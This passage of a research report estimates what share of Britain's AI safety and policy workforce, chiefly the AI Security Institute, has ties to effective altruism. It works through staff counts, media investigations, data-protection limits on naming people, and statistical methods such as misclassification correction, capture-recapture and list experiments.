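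The group, however, denied campaigning for longtermism or aligning itself with effective altruism in Novara Media's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* (2023). Both accounts could be true, since a group can grow out of a movement without adopting its label. A coder should record the group's origins and its description of itself separately, and shouldn't assume that either is true of its staff.

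Co-authorship is an even worse test of ties to effective altruism. Kemp and Belfield wrote *A Proposal for International AI Governance* with four other people, so counting a co-author's ties would link Kemp to the movement because of Belfield's first job.

### Twelve ties among sixty staff

Suppose that a researcher draws 60 people at random from the staff lists and finds ties for 12 of them. The share is 20%, but a different 60 would have given a somewhat different answer. A 95% interval gives a sense of how different. For a sample this small, Wilson's formula works well:

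interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found (0.2), n is the sample size (60) and z is 1.96, the usual value for a 95% interval. The formula gives (0.232 ± 0.106) ÷ 1.064, or about 12% to 32%.

The interval contains the true shares for which 12 ties would be an unsurprising result. If the true share were 12%, a sample of 60 would contain about seven ties on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so 12 would be high but believable. At 32%, the average would be about 19 and the standard deviation 3.6, so 12 would be low but still believable. In a workforce of 300, the interval corresponds to about 35 to 95 people with ties.

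The sample of 60 is a fifth of the whole population of 300, which narrows the interval slightly, to about 13% to 30%. To get within five percentage points either way, the researcher would need to code about 135 people, at which point she might as well code all 300.

Picking whole organisations instead of individuals makes the estimate less precise. Colleagues tend to resemble each other, partly because they recommend their friends for jobs, so ten people from one think tank tell us less about the workforce than ten people from ten employers. Suppose the 60 came from six organisations with ten staff each, and the correlation between colleagues' ties to effective altruism was 0.1. The sample would then be only as informative as about 32 people picked independently, and the interval would widen to about 10% to 37%.

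All these intervals account only for sampling error. If half the people with ties to effective altruism had left them out of their biographies, the true share would be about 40%, and coding more biographies would narrow the intervals without correcting the underestimate.

### The limits of naming people

A list of people and their links to a movement could harm those named, particularly if they work with a government that disputes the movement's influence. It may also be unlawful. The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, gives extra protection to data revealing "religious or philosophical beliefs". The law doesn't define "philosophical belief", and no British court or tribunal appears to have decided whether effective altruism is one.

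In *Grainger v Nicholson*, a 2009 case about an employee's views on climate change, the Employment Appeal Tribunal set out when a belief qualifies for protection from discrimination. The person must genuinely hold it, and it must be more than an opinion based on the information available at the time. It must also concern a weighty part of human life, be serious and coherent, and deserve respect in a democratic society. Someone who has built their career and giving around effective altruism could plausibly pass that test, but having once read an 80,000 Hours article would not be enough. Data protection law might not use the same test, so a careful researcher would treat any record of who is an effective altruist as protected.

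A past job is ordinary personal data, which has fewer restrictions, but using it to infer someone's beliefs may bring it under the stricter rules. Those rules still allow some uses, such as when people have given explicit consent or have clearly made the belief public themselves. They also include provisions for research with suitable safeguards.

The researcher should publish totals and name only people who, like Belfield and Kemp, have publicly described their own involvement. She should also avoid totals for very small groups, because readers can often work out who is in them. For example, anyone can find out which of GovAI's five leaders worked at Rethink Priorities. That count is acceptable only because GovAI itself published the job and the count doesn't classify his beliefs. Keeping the other names private makes the coding harder to check, so she should let a second team recode the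 saved pages in confidence and publish how often the two teams agreed.

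## How many of the government's AI safety and policy staff came through effective altruism?

No published figure shows how many of the British government's AI staff came through effective altruism (EA). Some count under the funding measure because they were fellows at GovAI or MATS. Others came from company laboratories, universities, the intelligence agencies and the ordinary civil service. Public records don't show how many came from each background. Journalists came closest to a count in 2023, when they investigated the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor. But they looked at only a handful of people and organisations, and AISI has hired most of its staff since then.

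### From one researcher to more than a hundred

When Ian Hogarth started as chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, the technology department had one AI researcher, who advised the secretary of state. Almost a year later, Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the team had grown to over 30 technical researchers.

| Date | Number | Who the number covers |
|---|---|---|
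| June 2023 | 1 | AI researchers in the technology department |
| Later in 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the Taskforce |
| February 2024 | 23 | New researchers since October |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers |
| September 2025 | 75 | All staff (McAleese's estimate, in FTEs) |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | Employees |
| September 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff |

A minister's answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, gives the figure of 14, and the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* gives the 23. The total of 37 is consistent with "over 30" if few people had left and the two counts barely overlap.

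The two figures for 2026 are harder to reconcile. A New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put AISI's total staff at roughly 100. Four months later, Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* put its technical staff alone at more than 100. AISI also employs policy specialists and operations staff, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director, Beaumont (2025), which doesn't say how many. McAleese estimated that AISI had two technical staff for every non-technical employee. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would mean about 150 people in all, the figure used in the middle estimate of 300 for the narrow count. If AISI has only 100 people, the narrow count falls to about 250.

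This growth limits what the 2023 evidence can show about AISI's current staff. Even if all 14 of the Taskforce's researchers had come through EA and still worked at AISI, they would make up less than 14% of its technical staff today. The total may soon rise again, since the government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

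### What AISI asks for, and what it pays

The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026) advertises jobs on a team that studies whether safety tests still work when a model can recognise them. Research scientists need hands-on experience with large language models and must be able to design and code experiments and criticise other people's research. Engineers need strong software skills and experience building systems for machine-learning research. Applicants go through up to six stages, including a technical assessment and three interviews. None of the requirements concerns an applicant's moral views or membership of a community.

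AISI does, however, list some experience as a "useful signal" in research scientists, including training or mentorship in technical AI safety, "such as through the MATS program or similar", and familiarity with alignment research. People with that experience are more likely than other machine-learning researchers to count as EA under the funding measure, because Coefficient Giving supports MATS.

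Even a modest preference for former fellows could change the make-up of the staff. Suppose 200 qualified people apply to AISI and 40 have done a safety fellowship. If AISI hires 10% of the former fellows and 5% of the others, it takes on four fellows and eight other people. Fellows would then be a third of the new staff but only a fifth of the applicants. AISI could have chosen them purely because the training had taught them to do the work, so the result wouldn't be evidence that it favours effective altruists.

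Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. AISI expects to pay £85,000 to £95,000 for this job, about half of it as a technical allowance on top of a civil service salary. The post is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists, but Mint reports that many of AISI's staff still took a pay cut to join. Those who did presumably care about the work or about public service, so both effective altruists and people who want to serve their country could be overrepresented among them.

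Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and worried that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He thought technical work close to policy was especially short of people, and that he could have more impact there than at a company. Before moving in April 2024, he consulted many people, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

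Irving's reasoning alone shouldn't count as a tie to effective altruism. He doesn't mention the movement in his account, and economists and charity managers, as well as effective altruists, ask where an extra person would make the most difference.

### Ways into AISI

The government has looked for staff in places where effective altruists gather. In June 2023 Matt Clifford, an investor who became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, appealed for staff at an EA conference. More than 20 AISI vacancies later appeared on the EA Forum, and 80,000 Hours has listed AISI jobs. Clifford's appeal is better evidence of a route from EA into government than the listings, because a senior figure approached the movement directly, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the audience applied.

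The careers of AISI's leaders are more informative, though they aren't a random sample of its staff. Seven senior people have held posts there:

- Oliver Ilott, its founding director, who was later promoted within the technology department
- Adam Beaumont, who replaced him and had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency
- Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, whose earlier career included GovAI
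- Irving, who came from DeepMind
- Christopher Summerfield and Yarin Gal, two academics who became research directors
- Konstantin Sietzy, deputy director of talent and operations, who sits on the board of 80,000 Hours

Sietzy's board seat is enough for the any-tie measure. Leung counts under the funding measure because of her job at GovAI, which also counts as work at an EA organisation if GovAI is on the coder's list. Going by these short descriptions, one or two of the seven have worked for or helped to run an EA organisation. A fuller search could find ties for the other five.

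The government also recruited outside the movement from the start. According to the AI Security Institute's *First Progress Report*, the Taskforce recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge in its first 11 weeks. By early 2024 AISI had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Some staff join early in their careers. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco and leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards.

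AISI also draws staff from the intelligence agencies. Beaumont, GCHQ's former AI chief, became AISI's interim director in September 2025, and his LinkedIn page shows he has held government jobs since 2007, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. GCHQ's director and the deputy national security adviser have sat on AISI's advisory board.

Three sources describe AISI's workforce differently, and none gives proportions. The New York Times wrote that staff came from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, while Mint listed AI safety organisations, academia and technology companies. AISI's job advertisement names Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and "top universities", the names most likely to attract applicants. Only Mint's list includes safety organisations, where EA ties are probably most common.

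Even a full list of previous employers wouldn't show how many people came through EA, because an engineer who joined AISI from DeepMind might have discovered AI safety through a student EA group. Some people join AISI on secondment, according to the advertisement, and a count could include them twice, as it could with GovAI's secondees.

### What The Citizens and Politico counted

In October 2023 The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published profiles of four people connected with the Taskforce: Clifford, David Krueger, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The Citizens described Christiano and Krueger as prominent in effective altruism.

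The figure of two out of four, or 50%, can't be used as an estimate for the whole Taskforce. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, a published version of the investigation, introduced the profiles with a question about which members the investigators had concerns about. If they chose people who looked worrying, the result is weak evidence about the other members.

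The four were not typical employees either. The Taskforce's first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), lists Christiano and Bengio as advisory board members and Clifford as the board's vice-chair. Krueger was one of only two people the Taskforce listed as expert researchers. The Citizens did not profile the board's national security officials or the rest of the 14 researchers.

The 50% also depends on what counts as a tie to effective altruism. Each measure gives a different result when applied to the profiles and Clifford's conference appearance.

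| Test | Who counts | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Christiano, if his public support for EA is enough | 25% |
| "Prominent" in EA, according to The Citizens | Christiano and Krueger | 50% |
| Funding | Christiano, Krueger and Bengio | 75% |
| Any tie | All four | 100% |

Krueger doesn't count under the self-description measure because he has called himself "EA-adjacent". Bengio counts under the funding measure because Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to Mila, the research institute he founded. Clifford counts only under the any-tie measure, because he appeared at the conference. The profiles don't cover how any of the four first became interested in AI safety, so they provide no figure for the route measure.

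The case against Krueger rested largely on five grants from EA bodies, listed by The Citizens and totalling $2.34 million. Byline Times reported that he had "personally received" about that much, but "personally" may be misleading, because grants of this size normally pay for a laboratory's students, staff and computing. Krueger had also worked as a freelance career mentor for 80,000 Hours, which is better evidence of involvement in the movement than the grants are.

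When Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as its executive director. These ties could matter to someone checking for conflicts of interest, but they don't help to estimate how many of the Taskforce's researchers came through EA.

In its own investigation that year, Politico looked at four organisations that had become partners of the Taskforce and reported that three of them had EA donors. This applies the funding measure to outside organisations that did research for the Taskforce, not to the government's own staff. Politico didn't establish whether any of the partners' employees moved into government or how those employees had entered the field.

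The four were also only the early partners. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* later listed nine, including Faculty, a British AI company, and the American research organisation RAND. If Politico's three were the only ones with EA donors, the share of partners (not staff) with such donors would drop from 75% to 33%. If all five newcomers had them too, it would rise to 89%.

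### The argument over influence

Critics mostly care about the workforce because they think it affects policy. The Citizens argued that the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit concentrated on distant threats to humanity because of both EA and the big technology companies, and that this left too little attention for present harms, such as biased algorithms, election disinformation and monopolies. The group asked why the government hadn't chosen researchers with a different outlook.

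The argument is that people with EA ties held important posts, gave priority to catastrophic risks, and thereby changed the government's priorities. The Citizens produced evidence for the first claim. The third is much harder to show, because people without EA ties could have wanted the same priorities. GCHQ, for instance, had a seat on the advisory board and has its own reasons to worry about cyberattacks.

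The summit is also only weak evidence that the government was leaning too far towards EA and existential risk. A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* said people had worried about this beforehand, but found that the programme left a lot of room for discussion.

The technology department did not respond to Byline Times' request for comment. The Taskforce had promised in its first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Such a policy should cover financial interests, but it may not cover a shared philosophy or group of friends.

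In February 2025 the Labour government distanced itself from the idea that AI safety was a doomsayers' cause. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He described its staff as scientists, not politicians. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

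Kyle's description of the staff doesn't show whether they have ties to the movement, since a scientist can also be an effective altruist. After its name changed, AISI still covered the subject that effective altruists care about most. Kyle said in the same speech that its researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control.

The loudest claims about EA in 2025 and 2026 came from the United States. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. That gap could have many causes, so the polling doesn't show what the foundation's money achieved. Fortune also quoted a defence of the funding as support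 for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and achieving its benefits.

The Trump administration was still attacking the movement a year later. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. In Europe, AlgorithmWatch complained in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that EA and longtermism had attracted powerful supporters and an outsized share of resources. Neither source provides evidence about who works in Whitehall.

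Much of the recent British criticism has concerned AI companies rather than effective altruism. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) argued that the government was handing power to businesses whose models it doesn't control. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) reported that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the Taskforce, had taken advisory roles with Anthropic and Microsoft, and that George Osborne, a former chancellor, had joined OpenAI. The Citizens had objected to both company and EA ties in 2023, and a count of AISI staff could record both. Someone who once held an EA-funded fellowship and later worked at Anthropic would count towards both totals.

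### Sixty-six names

Counting EA ties at AISI would require a list of its staff. The best public substitute may be AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which summarises two years of tests on more than 30 advanced AI systems and names 66 contributors, including Leung, Irving, Summerfield and Davies. A researcher could code the published careers of all 66 by the method already described for staff biographies.

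The list omits Gal, Sietzy and Beaumont, even though Beaumont was already running AISI when the document came out. It also omits everyone hired since December 2025 and staff whose work the document didn't draw on. It gives no job titles or employers, so the researcher would have to check whether each person was an employee, a secondee or an outside collaborator, and whether they had since left.

Suppose all 66 contributors still work at AISI and 13 of them, or 20%, have a tie to EA. If AISI has 150 staff, 84 people are missing from the list. The share of all staff with a tie could be as low as 9%, if none of those 84 had one, or as high as 65%, if all of them did. A less extreme assumption is that ties are between half and twice as common among the missing people as among the contributors, which gives a range of 14% to 31%. Checking the 66 biographies more carefully would not narrow that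 range much.

The missing people probably differ from the contributors. Administrators and policy specialists may be more likely to have come from elsewhere in the civil service, where ties to EA are presumably rarer. Staff from the intelligence agencies may also be less willing to have their names published. If so, the EA share among the 66 would be higher than the share among all staff. Hires since December 2025 could have raised or lowered the overall share, depending on how many came through programmes like MATS.

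Former intelligence officers are also hard to classify, even when their names are known. Transformer observed that Beaumont, like many people who have worked in intelligence, has little online presence. A coder would have to record many such people as "no biography" rather than "no tie".

### Policy officials and Downing Street

There is much less evidence about policy officials, because few of them publish research or appear on lists of contributors, and the organisation they work for has just changed. Computer Weekly reported that the new government of Andy Burnham decided in July 2026 to disband the technology department. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that responsibility for AISI would move to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office would also house an AI Taskforce to direct the government's AI strategy and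 encourage public services to use AI. This taskforce is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023.

The technology department's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit had about 32.9 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of the 2023–24 financial year, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). That is within the range of 12 to 40 people per government body used in the broad count's estimate for officials. But this is only one unit, some of its staff may not have worked on AI, and the headcount doesn't show how they got their jobs.

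At least some people doing policy work for the department came on secondment from GovAI, an EA-funded organisation. The number of secondees isn't public. Even ten would be only about 3% of the roughly 300 officials in the middle estimate, though they could have had far more influence than that on the subjects they worked on.

The Prime Minister's AI advisers are easier to identify, but there are too few of them for a percentage to mean much. In August 2025 Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser and began splitting her time between No 10 and AISI (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). Because she had worked at GovAI, counting that post alone would have given a share of 100% under the funding measure.

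Jade Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said she would become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and that the government would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser in due course. In October, EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) relayed a Guardian report that Burnham was also looking for an AI adviser for his policy unit, who would advise him on advanced AI, jobs and public services.

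AISI now has direct access to the Prime Minister. Burnham cited his conversations with the institute when he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and he asked it to publish a letter briefing him on the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The few people who write such a letter may affect policy more than a whole unit of officials elsewhere, but the share of staff who came through effective altruism gives every person equal weight.

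## What range results when the sources are combined and their errors counted?

Combining the EA Survey with the staff counts gives a first, crude estimate of the EA share. If 15% of the survey's British respondents worked on AI, and the survey reached between a quarter and a half of the community, there were 85 to 170 effective altruists in British AI work in late 2024. They would make up 29% to 59% of a workforce of 290, roughly the British total on McAleese's list. In a workforce of 600, near the bottom of the range for the broad count, they would make up 14% to 28%.

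These figures come from different dates. The survey is from late 2024, McAleese's list is from September 2025, and the narrow and broad counts are from autumn 2026. The figures also cover different groups, since the survey estimate includes some people, such as careers advisers, who belong in neither count.

### The survey estimate and the two workforces

Matching the numerator to the broad count takes two more assumptions. The first is that the middle estimate of 120 effective altruists grew by 20% a year, to about 170 in late 2026. The second is that 85% of those 170 had jobs the broad count includes. That leaves about 145 people, or 15% of the middle broad count of 960. The last column shows how much the 15% changes when only one input changes.

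| Input | Value used | Basis | Plausible range | Resulting broad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British respondents | 280 | Survey result | – | – |
| Share of them working on AI | 15% | Inferred from the worldwide figure | 13% to 19% | 13% to 19% |
| Fraction of the community that answered | 35% | Assumed, with weak evidence | 25% to 50% | 11% to 21% |
| Annual growth since 2024 | 20% | Assumed | 10% to 30% | 13% to 18% |
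| Fraction with jobs in the broad count | 85% | Assumed | 70% to 100% | 12% to 18% |
| Size of the broad workforce | 960 | Partly counted, mostly assumed | 534 to 1,435 | 10% to 27% |

The result depends most on the size of the workforce, then on the survey's coverage. Nobody knows whether there are 144 officials outside AISI or 480, and that alone would move the share between 13% and 18%. The share of British respondents who work on AI matters less, and 15% looks believable. In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss report that 23% of British respondents were students, so 42 AI workers would be about a fifth of the non-students.

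If every input's error pushed the broad share in the same direction, the share could be anywhere from 4% to 67%, but that is unlikely. If the errors are independent, some will offset others, and the range narrows to about 8% to 32%. Because the inputs are multiplied and divided, this calculation takes the logarithm of the ratio between each value used and the end of its range, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms. The narrower range isn't a 95% interval, because the input ranges are mostly judgements.

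Estimating the narrow share also requires an assumption about how many of the 145 work at organisations devoted to AI safety, because no published survey result establishes this. If 60% do, that is 87 people, or 29% of the 300 staff in the middle narrow count. The share would be 19% if 40% did and 39% if 80% did. Combining all the errors as before gives a range of about 15% to 58%.

Growth makes any of these estimates go out of date quickly. Dividing the 2024 numerator by the 2026 workforce would have given a broad share of 11% instead of 15%, only because the dates didn't match. Hiring can also change the share itself. AISI may have doubled from 75 to 150 staff in a year. If 30% of the first 75 had come through EA but only 10% of the next 75, the share would have dropped from 30% to 20% without anyone leaving. The 30% and 10% are invented, but a falling share would fit Asya's impression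 that newcomers increasingly discover AI safety without going through EA.

### Correcting a count of biographies

A researcher who codes staff biographies doesn't need to know how many effective altruists answered a survey. But she will miss some people with ties and wrongly count some people without them. The method's sensitivity is the fraction of people with ties whom it detects, and its specificity is the fraction of people without ties whom it correctly leaves out. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which dates from 1978:

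true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

People can be counted as having ties either correctly or by mistake, so the observed share is the true share times sensitivity, plus the share without ties times the false positive rate. Solving for the true share gives the formula.

Take the hypothetical count in which 12 of 60 biographies showed a tie, an observed share of 20%, and assume a specificity of 95%.

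| Sensitivity | True share | What happens among 100 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20 have ties and 16 are found; 4 others are wrongly counted |
| 50% | 33% | 33 have ties and about 17 are found; about 3 others are wrongly counted |
| 35% | 50% | 50 have ties and 17 or 18 are found; 2 or 3 others are wrongly counted |

The same 12 biographies could therefore mean that a fifth of staff have ties or that half do. The uncorrected figure in the first row is right by coincidence, because the four false positives offset the four people the coder missed.

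Some combinations of sensitivity and specificity are impossible. With a sensitivity of 15% and a specificity of 95%, the formula gives a true share of 150%, so those error rates could not have produced an observed share of 20%. A specificity below 80% is also impossible if the method works better than chance, because false positives alone would then push the observed share above 20%. The formula therefore rules out some guesses about the error rates, but it doesn't show which of the rest is correct.

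False positives matter most when few people have ties to EA. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study of the test's accuracy, one of 32 uninfected people had wrongly tested positive. Correcting for this error rate lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. In a government department where perhaps one official in 20 has such a tie, a couple of mistaken matches could account for much of the observed share.

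The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides that error by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For the 60 biographies, an estimate of 33% would have a 95% interval of about 11% to 56%, even if the researcher knew the error rates exactly. She could estimate those rates by asking some staff about their ties in confidence and comparing the answers with their biographies. If 20 people with ties and 40 without took part, and the comparison gave a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, the interval would widen to about 4% to 63%.

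Edwards and colleagues think lack of information about sensitivity and specificity may be the biggest obstacle to using the method. One response is to try many values. *Global prevalence and epidemiological dynamics of bovine ephemeral fever*, a meta-analysis of a cattle disease, repeatedly draws error rates from a plausible distribution and corrects the results with each draw. If every sensitivity between 35% and 80% is equally likely, and specificity is 95%, the middle estimate for the 60 biographies is 29%, and 95% of the estimates fall between 20% and 48%. That range excludes sampling error and would change with a different guess about the sensitivities.

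Error rates may also differ between employers. Suppose 30% of staff at both a small charity and a government agency have ties, but biographies reveal 70% of those ties at the charity and 20% at the agency. With the same specificity of 95%, the coder would record ties for 24.5% of staff at the charity and 9.5% at the agency, and might report a large difference that doesn't exist. She would need separate error rates for the two employers.

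### Estimating a hidden group from two lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many people appear on none of them. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish are in the next catch.

Suppose that one list names 40 people in British AI work who have attended an EA conference, and another names 50 who have done an EA-funded fellowship, with 20 people on both. The second list has caught half of the people on the first. If it also caught half of everyone else, its 50 people are half of the total, which must be 100. The two lists name 70 different people, so 30 are on neither. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which compares official and church records of deaths, uses an equivalent formula for the missing cases:

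missing = (only on the first list × only on the second list) ÷ on both = 20 × 30 ÷ 20 = 30

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails for lists of effective altruists, because EA organisations send people to each other. An 80,000 Hours adviser may suggest a fellowship, and its organisers may encourage fellows to attend a conference.

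Suppose 160 people actually have ties. Before any referrals, each list has 40 names, with 10 in common, and the formula correctly gives 40 × 40 ÷ 10 = 160. The conference organisers then persuade 10 more of their attendees to do the fellowship. The second list grows to 50 names and the overlap to 20, as in the first example, so the estimate falls to 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100, which is 60 too low.

*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls such people "precaptured". They are like fish that the ecologist kept from the first catch and tipped into the second. These fish add to the overlap but provide no information about how many are still in the lake.

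The estimate would be too low even without referrals, because keen people end up on many lists and others on none. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes that unequal chances of being listed are enough to make lists overlap too much. Suppose that 50 keen effective altruists each have a 60% chance of being on either list, and 100 people with looser ties each have a 10% chance. Each list would have about 40 names, 19 of them shared, and the formula would give 84 people instead of the true 150. It would probably miss people like Leah, the hypothetical AISI researcher who avoids the EA label.

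Occasionally the bias instead makes the estimate too high. Two full-time fellowships held over the same summer, for example, can't share participants that year, so the overlap between their lists would be too small. Very small overlaps are also unreliable in themselves, as *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* warns. If lists of 40 and 50 people had four in common, the estimate would be 500, and missing one match because of a misspelt name would raise it to 667.

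A third list helps to show whether the first two depend on each other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. But even three lists may leave the total uncertain. Jones, Hickman and colleagues used records of drug treatment, arrests and probation to estimate how many people in England used opiates or crack cocaine. Four models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. The models differed only in their assumptions about how the lists depended on each other, and the data could not show which assumptions were right.

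*Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Welton and colleagues, 2015) shows ways to reduce the problem. Equally good models put the number of people in Bristol who injected drugs at anywhere from 2,740 to 6,890. The estimates became much more consistent after the researchers removed people whom the criminal justice service had referred to treatment and those already in treatment when the year began. They then allowed for unstable housing, added data on drug-related deaths, and settled on 2,770. A similar approach for effective altruists would need records of who referred whom, which would be hard to reconstruct years later, and outside evidence as solid as death records, which doesn't seem to exist.

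The EA Survey's return rate, one of the clues to its coverage, can be used to make a capture-recapture estimate of the community's size, with the 2022 and 2024 surveys as the two lists. The estimate is 3,200 × 2,078 ÷ 730, or about 9,100 people, though keen survey-takers and people who left the movement bias it in opposite directions.

### Asking people who might hide the label

The most direct approach is to ask staff whether they consider themselves effective altruists, but some may not want to admit it. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort their answers only when four conditions hold. They must have some person or group in mind, think that person or group could learn or guess their answer, believe it would prefer a particular answer, and expect bad consequences if they give a different one. A civil servant could easily meet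 all four conditions if her own department ran the survey, but she might meet none if she trusted an outside researcher to keep the answers secret.

A list experiment is meant to break the second condition. The researcher randomly divides staff into two groups and gives one group four harmless statements, such as "I have a doctorate" and "I have lived abroad". The other group gets the same four plus "I consider myself an effective altruist". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, the difference of 0.2 implies that 20% consider themselves effective altruists, though nobody has said so individually. The protection fails for someone who agrees with all five statements, because a total of five reveals her answer to each.

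The harmless statements add a lot of noise. Blair and colleagues give the variance of the estimate when the groups are equal in size as:

variance = [s(1 − s) + 4V + 4C] ÷ (N − 1)

Here s is the true share, N is the number of participants, V is the variance of the number of harmless statements that people agree with, and C is the covariance between that number and the sensitive answer. In past experiments V averaged 0.75 and C averaged 0.025. With a true share of 20% and 300 participants, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval would run from roughly 0% to 40%. The interval would be that wide even if everyone in the narrow workforce took part, because only half of them would see the statement about effective altruism.

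A direct question has a much smaller random error than a list experiment, so it can be the better choice even if some people lie. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 1,000 people is better only if hiding shifts the direct answer by more than 5.6 percentage points (the corrected figure from their *Errata*). By the same reasoning, the threshold with 300 people is about 10 points. If 30% of the workforce were effective altruists, about a third of them would have to deny it before a list experiment became the better choice.

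That much denial would be unusual. Across 30 years of list experiments, answers shifted by an average of 3.5 points on questions where people might under-report. In studies of authoritarian countries, people overstated their support for the regime by about 14 points. British officials have far less to fear, but they might still worry about their careers. As noted earlier, 38% of people in the community had become less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly. That is a reason for caution, though it is a poor guide to how they would answer a confidential survey.

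Researchers can make list experiments more precise by showing everyone two lists of harmless statements and adding the sensitive statement to one of them. This double list experiment roughly halves the variance, which would reduce the standard error for 300 people from 10 points to about 7.

Randomised response hides individual answers with a spinner or a dice. Each person spins in private and, depending on the result, answers either "are you an effective altruist?" or "are you not an effective altruist?". The researcher hears "yes" or "no" but doesn't know which question the person answered. Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Size Determination for Interval Estimation of the Prevalence*, give the formula for this design, where p is the chance of getting the first question:

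true share = (share answering yes + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

This is the same correction used for biographies, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to p. The spinner is designed to misclassify people at a known rate, while a researcher coding biographies doesn't know the error rate.

Suppose p is 70% and 60 of 300 people are effective altruists. On average, 42 of the 60 get the first question and say yes, and 72 of the other 240 get the second question and say yes. Those 114 yeses are 38% of all answers, from which the formula recovers the true share of 20%. The standard error is about 7 points, which gives a 95% interval of 6% to 34%.

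Raising p to 90% would cut the standard error to about 3 points but weaken the privacy protection. About 69% of the people who said yes would then be effective altruists, compared with 37% before, and a nervous official might notice that a yes had become more revealing. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) finds more generally that designs chosen for statistical power can expose respondents to a greater loss of privacy.

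Britain has too few AI safety workers for these methods to be precise. *New non-randomised model to assess the prevalence of discriminating behaviour*, a pilot study of a related counting method for drug use, recommended 1,839 respondents in one scenario where a tenth of people had used the drug, which is more than the highest estimate of the broad workforce. Estimates for individual employers would be even less precise. A standard list experiment on AISI's 150 or so staff would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

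### Ranges by measure and employer

Very few combinations of employer and measure have enough evidence for a number. In the table, a dash means that nothing supports one.

| Employer | Self-description | Route | Funding | Any tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dedicated organisations (narrow count) | 15% to 58% (weak) | 23% to 43% (very weak) | At least 17% (fair) | At least 17% (fair) |
| Dedicated organisations except AISI | – | – | At least 33% (fair) | At least 33% (fair) |
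| AISI | – | – | – | – |
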